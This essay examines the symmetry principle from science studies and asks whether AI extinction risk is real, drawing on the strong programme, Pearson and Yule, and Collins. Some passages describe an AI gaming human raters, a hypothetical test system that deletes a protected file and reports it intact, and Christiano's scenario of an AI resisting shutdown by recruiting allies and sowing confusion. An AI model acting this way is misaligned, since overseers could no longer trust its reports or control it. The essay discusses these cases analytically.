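# The symmetry principle in science studies and the question of whether AI risk is real

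## Two questions about AI risk

The symmetry principle is a methodological rule in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people develop, dispute and come to accept scientific knowledge and technologies. It requires analysts to explain beliefs regarded as true and beliefs regarded as false by the same types of cause. Researchers who apply the rule to the dangers of artificial intelligence can describe who argues that AI is dangerous, who funds them and who disagrees, without judging whether the dangers are real. Critics think this avoids the main question, while defenders consider it methodological discipline.

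The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* shows what the disagreement is about. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks on which modern AI runs, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the systems in question. Executives at Microsoft also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not. Staff verified signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

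First-order assessment is inquiry into whether a risk exists, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Second-order study is inquiry into how people come to believe, dispute or act on claims about a risk, including who believes the claims and what happens because they say so in public.

For a first-order assessor, the sentence is mostly a starting point. It contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Its main verb is "should", so it is a judgement about priorities, and it depends on at least two claims, that the chance of extinction is large enough to matter and that people can reduce it. To test those claims, an assessor has to examine AI systems, how companies train them, and the arguments about how more capable systems would behave. The list of names is at best indirect evidence, because it shows that informed people believed the claim but doesn't include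 their reasons.

A second-order researcher studies the names on the statement and its wording. The Center explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement would help to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the worry. Common knowledge here means that each person knows the others are worried, and knows that the others know this too. The organisers announced the statement in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, and said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without ridicule. So the organisers' stated purpose was partly social, and a researcher can check whether they achieved it.

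The Center's press release was headed "Top AI Scientists Warn" and put the risk on the scale of nuclear war, a stronger claim than the sentence itself makes. The German broadcaster DW's report, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), described much the same list of people by their business roles. Both descriptions were accurate, but a warning from scientists invites a different degree of trust than one from executives, and a sociologist would want to know which version spread further. None of this counts against the claim, since people with a true warning also want others to hear it.

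### What the feared event is

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. Developers train a modern AI model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a good score, rather than by writing out its goals line by line. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Hinton's objection that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people had in mind. A model could learn to please or fool the rater, and the difference might be hard to notice while its tasks are small and easy to check.

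The argument for catastrophe adds further steps. If an AI system became better than people at planning, persuasion and computer hacking, and its goals differed from theirs, people who tried to correct it or switch it off would stand in the way of those goals. The system would have the means to stop them. Every step can be disputed, including whether AI systems will have goals stable enough for the argument to apply. Misalignment also differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, because a misalignment catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it.

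### How sociologists came to study the content of science

Sociologists studied scientists for decades before they studied scientific claims. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton led the main approach of the mid-twentieth century, which examined science as a profession and an institution with its own careers, rewards and norms. It did not examine what scientists concluded about atoms or cells. *Here and Everywhere* (Shapin, 1995) describes the older sociology of knowledge as concerned with how, and how far, "social factors" might influence the products of the mind. This description treats society as an outside influence on thinking that could in principle go on without it.

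In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that we should learn what scientific rationality is from actual episodes in the history of science rather than from a philosopher's prior definition of reason. Younger sociologists took this as permission to examine everything scientists do, without deciding in advance which parts were legitimate. They wanted to consider "all the factors causally relevant to the acceptance of a scientific idea", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, including those the researcher might think should be irrelevant.

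In Edinburgh in the 1970s, David Bloor and Barry Barnes turned this attitude into the strong programme, which has four tenets, including the symmetry principle. Bloor began *Knowledge and Social Imagery* by asking whether sociology could explain "the very content and nature of scientific knowledge". *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies*, a survey of the twenty years of controversy that followed, starts from the same question and links strong resistance to the new sociology with old ideas about what science is.

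The studies from this period were more concrete than the slogans. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer studied the seventeenth-century dispute between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes over what experiments with a vacuum pump could prove. Andrew Pickering traced how competing professional interests influenced the interpretation of experiments in particle physics. Others observed scientists at work. Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year with a plant science laboratory in California, and Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar wrote a classic account of a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute. The Edinburgh sociologists tended to look for large social causes, such as political ideologies or the interests of a profession. The laboratory ethnographers doubted that society stands outside the laboratory and acts on it, and they followed the daily work by which a result becomes a fact.

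STS today is broader than either group. According to *What is 4S?*, its main learned society, the Society for Social Studies of Science, dates from 1975 and includes historians, anthropologists, philosophers and working engineers as well as sociologists. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, divides the field into two streams, and AI risk belongs in both. One concerns the nature of science, including what makes a scientific fact credible. The other concerns the effects and control of science, including how societies should measure risks and set safety standards.

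The Harvard page also attributes to Kuhn's influence a view of scientific facts as products of socially conditioned investigation "rather than as objective representations of nature". Second-order study doesn't require a position this strong, because a researcher can trace how a fact came to be accepted and still think that it represents nature accurately.

### Why AI risk attracts this kind of study

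The feared event lies in the future, so nobody can inspect it. People who argue about it have to rely on theory, analogy, the behaviour of present systems and one another's estimates, all of which leave much room for judgement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk, go further and hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and that researchers can only judge how plausible they are. This seems right about extinction itself but too strong about the steps that would lead to it, since researchers can already test whether an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

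Experts also disagree widely. In one paper in the review, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. In another, the philosopher David Thorstad finds no good evidence for the runaway growth in machine intelligence that many such arguments assume. When capable people read much the same record and disagree this much, it is natural to look at what else differs between them, such as their discipline, their starting assumptions and the colleagues they trust.

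Governments have responded to warnings of AI catastrophe while experts still disagree about them. In September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Commission later appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies legally liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues present these episodes as signs that talk of catastrophe was already shaping policy. Critics they cite complain that this talk drew lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI was causing at the time.

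Bareis and colleagues take a position on whether the risk is real. They conclude that the predicted futures are "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have in place of the real ones, and that policymakers need not give them priority. They base this on a search of two academic databases in September 2024, which found 233 items. After removing duplicates and off-topic papers, they read the remaining 81 closely. Almost none discussed the chips, money or politics on which AI development depends, and many treated machine consciousness or general intelligence as inevitable. This is a useful finding about the academic literature. It is weaker support for a conclusion about the risk, because the search left out blogs, books and commentaries, where the team acknowledges the debate largely takes place and where there may be better arguments.

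### A dispute with a deadline

People who object to agnostic studies of AI risk argue that if AI might take control from humanity within years, the question that matters is whether it will, and that a scholar who explains the alarm without asking whether it is justified has not addressed that question. They also object that explaining the alarm by funding, friendships and rhetoric tends to make it look unfounded, although nobody has argued that it is.

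Defenders of the method reply that an analyst who decides beforehand which side is right will attribute that side's views to evidence and the other side's to motives, and so will overlook the first side's interests and the second side's reasons. They also argue that training in sociology equips people to find out how a claim came to influence a parliament or a company, but not to settle a technical question that divides computer scientists.

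The objection would have less force if the danger were remote, but some of the people closest to the technology think it is near. The researcher Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto that Hinton hosts, from 9 to 11 November 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

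He opened by telling the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By this he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by slowing the work down, but thought it would still be exceptionally high. On a podcast the following week, he said there was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he was speaking as a private citizen. He also conceded that few others shared his view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms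 until they had better security.

These numbers are one expert's judgement. There are no past takeovers to check them against, and they depend on assumptions about how fast companies move and how governments respond. But even if Christiano's estimate is ten times too high, there would still be about a one in a hundred chance, within a year, of what he called the end of human self-determination, which is enough to make the first-order question pressing.

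The lectures would interest a second-order researcher too. Field's article in *Forbes Australia* labels Christiano as "formerly of OpenAI", while Constantin's headline, three days later, calls him an OpenAI board member. Readers of the first may think he is free to speak, while readers of the second may think he has a stake in the company. Christiano's own argument is more interesting. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes his Tuesday lecture, in which he argued that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person watching a government try to shut the system down might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. If he is right, the size of the risk depends partly on what people believe about AI risk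 and whom they trust on the subject.

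## The symmetry principle and the case for it

A researcher who wants to explain why people trust one account of AI risk and dismiss another must first decide what counts as an explanation. David Bloor proposed four rules for such explanations, the tenets of the strong programme, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Kusch quotes Bloor's wording in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*.

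The first tenet, causality, is that researchers should look for the conditions that bring about belief. Bloor expected social causes to work alongside other causes. The second, impartiality, requires researchers to explain both true and false beliefs, both rational and irrational ones, and both successes and failures. The third, symmetry, concerns the form of those explanations: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." The last, reflexivity, is that sociologists must be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

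Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. Suppose a historian cites measurements of the sea floor to explain why geologists accepted continental drift, and loyalty to their teachers to explain why earlier geologists rejected it. The historian has explained both beliefs, which satisfies impartiality, but has used evidence to explain the belief we now accept and social pressure to explain the one we now reject, which breaks symmetry. To restore symmetry, the historian would also ask what evidence the earlier geologists had and which loyalties helped the later ones change their minds.

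The rule requires the same types of cause on both sides, but the particular causes can differ. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, notes that Bloor has repeatedly had to clarify this. For example, if two scientists disagree because they trained in different laboratories, training is the type of cause for both of their beliefs.

### The sociology of error

Bloor was arguing against an approach that its opponents call the sociology of error, which explains mistakes by social causes and holds that correct beliefs need no such explanation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided the history of science into an internal part, which philosophers can reconstruct as rational, and an external remainder, which they leave to psychology and sociology. Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, made this into a rule that sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits cannot, which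 he called the arationality assumption. *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (Freedman, 2005) quotes the rule from Laudan's 1977 book. Bloor complained that in histories of this kind "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation".

Phrenology shows why the division is awkward. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh believed that the mind had about 30 innate faculties, each in its own part of the brain, and that they could read a person's faculties from the shape of the skull. A sociologist of error would find this easy to explain, since the theory is false and the rising middle class liked it. But the phrenologists also mapped the folds of the brain in great detail and were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have distinct functions.

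In a 1979 study that Kusch summarises, Steven Shapin explained the phrenologists' whole doctrine by one set of interests. They were curious about the brain. They also wanted to make sense of a society in which trade and industry were displacing the old aristocracy, and a theory of many separate mental faculties suited a society with many professions. Shapin didn't sort the doctrine into true and false parts before explaining it. It is hard to see how he could have found separate motives for the two, since the same people produced both in the same research.

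### Why truth does not explain belief

The main argument for symmetry starts with a scientist deciding whether to accept a new theory. She judges it by instrument readings, published results, her training and the word of her colleagues. She can't also check this evidence against the truth, because the only way to find out whether the theory is true is to gather more evidence. A scientist who accepts a theory that later turns out to be false is in the same position, because he can't tell from his evidence that it is misleading.

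So each scientist believed the theory because of the evidence as they understood it, and the theory's truth made no separate contribution. They would have believed it just as firmly if the same evidence had turned up in a world where the theory was false. The philosopher Ian Hacking makes a similar point about cosmology. A scientist might have come to accept the Big Bang theory for many reasons, but its truth would not be one of them.

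A historian who writes that people accepted a theory because it was true is also reasoning in a circle. The explanation relies on today's verdict on the theory, which came out of the process the historian wants to explain. If scientists later change their minds, the historian has to rewrite the explanation, although nothing about the past has changed.

Someone could still say that evidence moves people who are right, while those who are wrong are moved by something else. Barry Barnes and Bloor replied in *Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge* (1982) that a fact is evidence for a theory only against a background of assumptions. Shahryari sets out the supporting argument, which starts from underdetermination, the idea that any body of evidence is compatible with several theories. Scientists therefore need further criteria, such as simplicity. They disagree about what those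 criteria are and how to apply them, and their community's consensus settles the matter. So training and convention help produce well-supported beliefs as well as mistaken ones.

Barnes and Bloor claimed that all beliefs are on a par with respect to the causes of their credibility. The claim is only that a sociologist has as much reason to ask why people believe in astronomy as why they believe in astrology. Many readers took it to mean that all beliefs are equally good. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said that critics had mistaken "equal curiosity" for equal validity. He pointed out that the symmetry principle assumes some beliefs are true and others false, since otherwise there would not be two groups to treat alike.

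### Pearson, Yule and the measurement of association

The dispute between the statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule is one of the best-known cases the Edinburgh school studied. Donald MacKenzie told its history in a 1978 article, *Statistical Theory and Social Interests*, and in his book *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). Barnes supervised MacKenzie's doctorate, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Donald Angus MacKenzie*.

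The two men disagreed about how to measure the connection between two yes-or-no characteristics. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, Yule (1912) used figures for 4,703 smallpox patients in Sheffield in 1887–88.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 3,951 | 200 |
| Unvaccinated | 278 | 274 |

About 95 per cent of the vaccinated patients recovered, against 50 per cent of the others. To express the strength of the connection in one number, Yule used a coefficient he called Q. If the four cells are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, then

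Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Here *ad* is 3,951 × 274 = 1,082,574 and *bc* is 200 × 278 = 55,600. Q is therefore 1,026,974 divided by 1,138,174, or about 0.90. It would be 0 if vaccination and recovery were unconnected, and 1 if no vaccinated patient had died.

Yule also thought it very important that a measure of how well a treatment works should not depend on how many people happen to receive it, and Q does not. If the authorities had vaccinated twice as many people and the death rates had stayed the same, *a* and *b* would both double. Then *ad* and *bc* would double too, and Q would not change.

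Pearson instead assumed that a continuous quantity lay behind each yes-or-no characteristic. In a smallpox table of his own, he labelled the columns for recovery and death "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred", and the rows "Degree of effective vaccination". He also assumed that the two hidden quantities jointly followed a normal distribution, which one can picture as a smooth hill seen from above. The table's divisions cut the hill into four parts. Pearson's coefficient, which statisticians now call the tetrachoric correlation, is the correlation between the hidden quantities that would put the observed share of patients in each part.

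To calculate Pearson's measure, one first finds where the cuts must fall to match the row and column totals, then solves an equation with infinitely many terms. Yule reported that four terms might be enough in a favourable case and twelve might barely be enough in a bad one. For the Sheffield patients, it gives about 0.77. The two measures can also disagree about which table shows the strongest connection. Yule constructed three tables with the same Q, and Pearson's method gave them 0.31, 0.28 and 0.19.

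Both Yule and Pearson had arguments. Yule objected that people who have died of smallpox are "all equally dead", so there was no need for a hidden scale of deadness, and that nobody could check for such a scale from four numbers. He also tested Pearson's assumption of a normal distribution in a case where that was possible. Pearson had measured the inheritance of eye colour from a table with eight shades, which he had to divide into two groups before he could use his coefficient. If the assumption were right, it should hardly matter where he divided them. Yule tried four ways of dividing the table for fathers and sons and got values from 0.28 to 0.58, compared with the 0.55 Pearson had published.

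MacKenzie explained the disagreement by what each man wanted a coefficient for. Pearson was a eugenicist, who believed that society should influence who had more children, and he wanted to measure the strength of heredity. For height he could use the ordinary correlation coefficient, but his data on eye colour and teachers' ratings of pupils' ability came in categories. To argue that mental characteristics were inherited as strongly as physical ones, he needed a coefficient for categories on the same scale as the one for height. His coefficient was on that scale if its assumptions held, but Q was not.

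Yule had no such programme. He worked on questions such as vaccination and poor relief, where the data really were yes-or-no categories and he wanted to know whether a treatment or policy was associated with an outcome. He did not need his results to be on the same scale as those for height, so he had little reason to accept Pearson's assumptions.

MacKenzie's explanation is symmetrical because it attributes both preferences to the same type of cause, a research goal. He did not say that Yule saw the data clearly while eugenics blinded Pearson. *Karl Pearson and eugenics* (2013) comes closer to that kind of explanation. It examines Pearson's study of Jewish schoolchildren as an example of how personal opinions can lead a talented scientist to misleading results. That is reasonable to investigate, but it explains an error and doesn't call for a matching account of why other statisticians reasoned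 well.

MacKenzie's account also fits a concession by Yule, who listed a few conditions that any coefficient of association must meet and said that every coefficient meeting them was legitimate. The choice between them had to depend on matters such as ease of calculation and simplicity of meaning, so a statistician's goals could decide it. In his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule admitted that Pearson's coefficient was more widely used, though he considered it of "doubtful advantage".

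MacKenzie also connected these goals with social class. He argued that eugenics served the interests of the professional middle class, whose standing depended on its expertise. This part of his argument is weaker, particularly for Yule, whose lack of enthusiasm for eugenics is little evidence of whose interests he served. The sociologist Steve Woolgar criticised explanations that appeal to interests more generally. The link between each man's research and his choice of coefficient is easier to accept, since both men's published work shows what they were trying to calculate.

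A symmetrical account must also include the eye-colour test, which was evidence against Pearson on his own terms. Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in 1913 with a defence of more than a hundred pages, so a historian can study why the test failed to persuade them.

### The physical world as a cause

The Pearson–Yule dispute is a fairly easy case for symmetry, because neither coefficient is the one true measure of association. Bloor also applied the principle to a harder case, a dispute about the charge of the electron, which does have one true value. In the early twentieth century the physicist Robert Millikan concluded that electric charge comes in units of a fixed size, the charge of one electron, while his rival Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Physicists now think Millikan was basically right.

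Bloor accepts that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief. In Briatte's interview, he said it was a "completely indefensible reading" of the strong programme, though a common one, that electrons had nothing to do with it and social forces alone decided the outcome. He adds that electrons also affected Ehrenhaft's apparatus, so they were a common factor behind two different responses. The sociologist wants to explain the difference between those responses, which a common factor can't do. Harry Collins, by contrast, treats the natural world as if it had no influence on what scientists believe, and Bruno Latour extends symmetry to humans and non-humans.

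The philosopher Tim Lewens thinks that Bloor's point holds only for some disputes. In an example that Kusch recounts, Jim enters a cave and sees the legendary creature Bigfoot hiding there, while John sleeps outside. Any explanation of why only Jim believes that Bigfoot is in the cave has to mention Bigfoot. Barnes and Bloor had allowed for this in 1982, when they said that analysts must take account of people's different exposure to reality. The physical world can be left out of the comparison only when both sides have been exposed to the same part of it.

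Nick Tosh, another philosopher, takes the objection further. He argues that the differences between Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's experimental setups explain their different conclusions only if electrons exist and have roughly the charge that Millikan measured. Only a true belief can be caused partly by the fact it describes. This seems right, and it limits the argument that truth never explains belief. But a historian can use the same physics to explain why Ehrenhaft's apparatus gave the readings it did, though this means giving up neutrality about the physics. The explanations of both men's conclusions would then cite the same types of cause, namely electrons, equipment and interpretation.

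That is a small sacrifice when physicists settled the question a century ago, but a larger one in an ongoing dispute, because there is no agreed answer to rely on. Forecasts raise a further difficulty. Tosh notes that tomorrow's rain can't cause today's belief that it will rain, but that present atmospheric conditions can cause both the rain and the belief. Similarly, features of present AI systems might be both causing some people's alarm and leading towards a catastrophe. The people in the dispute disagree about whether they are.

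### Reasons as causes

Laudan accepted that truth could not explain belief, since nobody has direct access to it. But he objected in *The Pseudo-Science of Science?* (1981) that reasoning can explain belief. Some people adopt a belief after weighing the evidence and others without weighing it, and these look like different causal processes. Laudan thought it unscientific to decide, before doing the research, whether one type of cause produces all beliefs.

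The Edinburgh school replies that reasoning is itself partly social. People learn from others what counts as a good argument and when to stop checking. The dispute between Pearson and Yule also shows how rarely serious scientific disputes divide people who reason from people who don't. Both men gave detailed arguments, so saying that Yule had reasons wouldn't explain why he disagreed with Pearson. Laudan's objection is stronger when one side refused to look at the evidence or invented data. A symmetrical study can report such conduct, but must treat it as a different cause of belief from careful checking.

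Shahryari finds a tension in Bloor's reply. Bloor accuses his opponents of using two types of cause, reasons for rational beliefs and social causes for irrational ones. But he also says that reasons are a kind of social cause. If so, his opponents have used only one type of cause, and their explanations are symmetrical after all. Shahryari prefers to resolve this by saying that social factors make up only part of a reason. Reasons and social causes then remain different, and social factors still play a role in every belief.

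Freedman accepts the relativism of the strong programme but criticizes symmetry as a rule for describing how people form beliefs. Bloor and Barnes never say how to sort causes into types. If a grudge, a mind-altering drug and a commitment to logical consistency count as the same type, "type" means very little. If they count as different types, symmetry prevents researchers from saying that a standard of reasoning was the decisive cause. In one of her examples, she sees a bird on a windowsill one morning and simply believes that it is there. The next day she asks herself whether she was awake and the light was good, and decides that her belief was reliable. She has the same belief on both days, but on the second day her standards are among its causes.

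Freedman is right that Bloor and Barnes left "type" too vague. Her examples count less against the idea behind the rule, which is that analysts should not choose an explanation based on their own verdict on the belief. In her main example, a woman's religious community held her responsible for having been raped, and the woman blamed herself because no other view fitted the standards she had learned there. Freedman doesn't share this belief, yet she explains it by the woman's commitment to standards of reasoning, the same type of cause she uses in the bird example. A researcher following the symmetry principle could give the same explanation.

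In *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Iseda worries that a sociologist who only stresses that science is one social activity among others will not ask why it is so much better at controlling things. Aeroplanes designed with aerodynamics fly, for example, and nobody could build one by gazing into a crystal ball. If sociologists found a country with an unusually low crime rate, they would normally look for the institutions responsible, and Iseda wants them to do the same for science. His proposal keeps the same type of explanation for good and bad reasoning, but adds a comparison of how well each works.

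### Self-refutation and relativism

The oldest objection to the strong programme is that it refutes itself. If social causes discredit the beliefs they produce, then they also discredit the sociologists' beliefs, which have social causes according to the reflexivity tenet. Bloor rejects the premise that social causes discredit beliefs, because a belief can have a cause and still be true and well supported.

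David Papineau gave philosophical support to this answer in a 1988 paper that Kusch discusses. He prefers the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that leads to many more true beliefs than false ones. Ambition, for example, might make the process more reliable by leading a scientist to check a result twice. On another view, a belief is justified only if the believer is conscious of good reasons for it, so any social influence looks like contamination. Papineau agrees that science would be in trouble if social factors were its only causes, but he doesn't think the case studies show that they are.

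A second version of the charge concerns relativism. In their 1982 paper, Barnes and Bloor denied that any standards are really rational "as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". Critics ask whether that statement is itself only locally accepted and, if so, why anyone else should believe it. Bloor replied to Briatte that relativism is simply the denial of absolute knowledge. He accepts that all knowledge, including his own, is partial and open to revision. This avoids the contradiction, but the claim is milder than the one he and Barnes made in 1982. Many people who think science discovers objective facts would also say that scientific knowledge is open to revision.

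Lewens is one of them. As a scientific realist, he holds that successful theories are approximately true of a world that exists independently of us, and he argues that a realist can accept symmetry. Imagine two people with equally good eyesight. One looks into an ordinary square room, and the other looks into an Ames room, which has slanted walls but looks square from the viewing point. Both believe they are looking at a square room, and the same account of eyes and brains explains both beliefs, although only the first is true.

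Lewens rejects the step from symmetry to relativism. Our standards may be reliable even if we can't prove it to people who hold other standards. Kusch doubts that this is enough to defeat the relativist. Still, the argument that people at the time could not see the truth doesn't show that all standards are equally likely to lead to it. A researcher who agrees with Lewens can explain Pearson and Yule by the same types of cause and still conclude that Yule was right about the eye-colour tables.

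## How much of the world the analyst sets aside

An analyst who follows the symmetry principle brackets the claims under study, which means setting aside whether they are true for the purposes of the study. The analyst might set aside the truth of a single disputed claim or ignore the natural world altogether. Sociologists of science have disagreed for decades about how much to set aside, and their answers lead to different accounts of the same event.

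Suppose a company is testing a new AI system. The testers tell it to tidy a folder but keep one file. It deletes the file, then reports that the file is intact. Some testers conclude that the system deceived them. Others think it made two mistakes, deleting the file and then writing the sort of report that usually follows such a job. A sociologist studies why they disagree.

### Putting a claim in brackets

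The sociologist sets aside the disputed claim that the system deceived the testers, along with anything that presupposes an answer to it. She can't write that the alarmed testers "noticed" the deception or that their colleagues "missed" it, because both words imply that it happened. She can't say that the alarmed testers "overreacted" either, but she can say that they "concluded" or "argued" that the system deceived them.

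The analyst can still take a lot for granted. Everyone agrees that the file is gone and that the report described it as intact, so she can state both as facts. She can also say who read the full log, who had worked on earlier systems, and whose bonus depended on the release date. If someone argues that the log is faulty, she must set aside its contents too. She may have her own opinion about the deception, as long as no step in her explanation relies on that opinion.

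It is less obvious when the analyst should stop setting the world aside. A historian of a revolution can write that wheat prices rose and people then rioted, and rely on economists for the prices. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses this example to ask why historians of science shouldn't rely on physicists in the same way. The usual objection is that this would be circular, which Bouterse points out is a problem only if our own belief depends on the episode under study. We have so many independent reasons to think that the Earth goes round the Sun that a historian of the Galileo controversy can safely assume it.

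Bouterse separates circularity from the simpler problem of uncertainty. An outsider to a current dispute may not trust anyone's verdict yet. This gives the sociologist a good reason to set aside the claim about deception, but that reason would no longer hold if the testers found decisive evidence. She could also finish her explanation and then examine the claim herself as separate work.

### Three claims about truth

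*Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (Collins 2014) uses the Catholic Mass to explain what symmetry implies about truth. Many people in the south of Ireland believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, while many in Northern Ireland believe they only represent them. A sociologist would explain both beliefs by upbringing. Collins, who is an atheist, says the southern belief could still be correct, because the symmetrical view "simply has nothing to say on the matter".

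An asymmetrical explanation requires much stronger assumptions. To explain only the northern belief by upbringing, the analyst would have to claim that the bread really changes and that southerners can perceive the change more or less directly. Otherwise, if southerners rely on what parents and priests have told them, upbringing explains their belief too.

Saying that truth is irrelevant to an explanation is different from saying that nobody can know the truth, or that there is no truth to know. If the sociologist in the AI test said she could explain why the testers disagree without knowing whether the system deceived them, she would be making a choice of method. If she said that nobody could ever know whether an AI system was deceiving its testers, she would be making a claim about tests, which a good enough test could refute. If she said there was no fact about whether it deceived them,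 she would need a philosophical argument, perhaps that deception requires intentions and that a machine has only the intentions that observers attribute to it.

People easily shift from one of these positions to another. When Bareis, Ackerl and Heil wrote that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of AI catastrophe, they were making a claim about the limits of knowledge rather than bracketing the predictions, and that claim needs its own defence.

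In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins says that until 1981 he thought he was proving "that the world really was relative". He then realised that his case studies couldn't prove this. They showed that the evidence in scientific disputes is so open to different readings by different groups (interpretative flexibility) that an observer can't see nature determining who is right, though it might be. He became what he calls a methodological relativist, someone who treats truth as irrelevant to explaining belief and takes no position on whether truth exists.

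His later wording was not always so careful. In a 1993 book with Trevor Pinch, he called the theory of relativity "a truth brought about by agreement", which sounds like his earlier view. Bouterse reads such remarks as overstatements, made in arguing against people who think a few decisive experiments forced physicists to accept the theory.

### When behaviour can explain belief

Bloor's strong programme sets aside less of the world than the other versions. Bloor let electrons be one cause of Millikan's belief, and a sociologist who follows him can likewise say that the AI system's behaviour helped cause the testers' alarm. But both groups of testers saw the same deletion and report, so she would look at differences in their training or their experience with earlier systems to explain why they disagree.

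Whether a cause common to both sides matters depends on the question. Bouterse gives the example of two people who go out in the rain, only one of them with an umbrella. The umbrella explains why only one got wet. But if someone asks why the wet person is wet rather than dry, the answer is that it rained. Similarly, the existence of electrons can't explain why Millikan rather than Ehrenhaft believed in them, but it might explain why Millikan believed in electrons rather than in smaller charges.

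This matters more for AI than it did for physics, because electrons did not change during the dispute about them, while companies release new AI systems every few months. If testers are more worried this year than last, it may be because this year's systems behave worse. Bloor's version of symmetry lets the sociologist consider that explanation.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins sets aside much more. Iseda quotes his 1983 rule that analysts must treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". Collins thinks a similar phrase of his may hold a record for being quoted out of context. By "as though", he is telling sociologists how to work, not denying that the world affects us.

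He came to the problem as a doctoral student in the 1970s, while studying how people learned to build a new kind of laser. It was easy to tell who had succeeded, because a working laser made its target smoke or burst into flames. Everyone who had a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one. For comparison, he also interviewed physicists building detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. The American physicist Joseph Weber had reported in 1969 that his detector had found some.

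While driving across Nevada, Collins realised that he couldn't tell which detectors worked. Some physicists thought a working detector should register waves, as Weber's did, while others thought it should register nothing, because apparatus of this kind couldn't detect gravitational waves. Collins recalls in the interview with Fetz that for about 20 minutes he believed he had ruined his doctorate. Then he saw that the physicists couldn't tell either, and that how they decided which detectors worked was a better question than his original one.

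Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But to find out whether a detector is good, they need to know whether there are waves for it to detect. Building a better detector doesn't remove the problem, because physicists would have to know the right result to recognise the new detector as better.

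By 1975, however, physicists had agreed that something was wrong with Weber's experiment. When Collins asked them why they trusted some experiments more than others, they mentioned the experimenters' honesty and personality, the reputation of their laboratories, whether they worked in industry and even their nationality. Many also said that Weber's detector had failed a calibration, a check against a signal of known strength. Collins replied that a detector's response to another kind of signal doesn't guarantee the same response to gravitational waves.

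Iseda also reports the reply of Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history of experiments. Weber had said that his critics found nothing because they processed the signals differently. A few of them then tried his method too and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Franklin concluded that physicists had been reasonable to reject Weber's result, even though no formal rule required it. Collins answered that he had never called them unreasonable, and that reasonableness is itself "a social category".

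Franklin and Collins disagree less than they seem to. A history that follows Collins's rule could include all of Franklin's reasons, as arguments that physicists made and found convincing. It would leave out only the further explanation that the other detectors found nothing because there was nothing they could have detected.

Collins defends this omission as the ordinary scientific practice of studying one cause at a time and holding everything else constant. But holding something constant is different from treating it as if it had no effect. A botanist who grows all her seedlings at 20 degrees can compare fertilisers, but she can't conclude that temperature doesn't matter. For the same reason, Collins's studies can show that social factors influenced the verdict on Weber, but not how much they mattered compared with the evidence.

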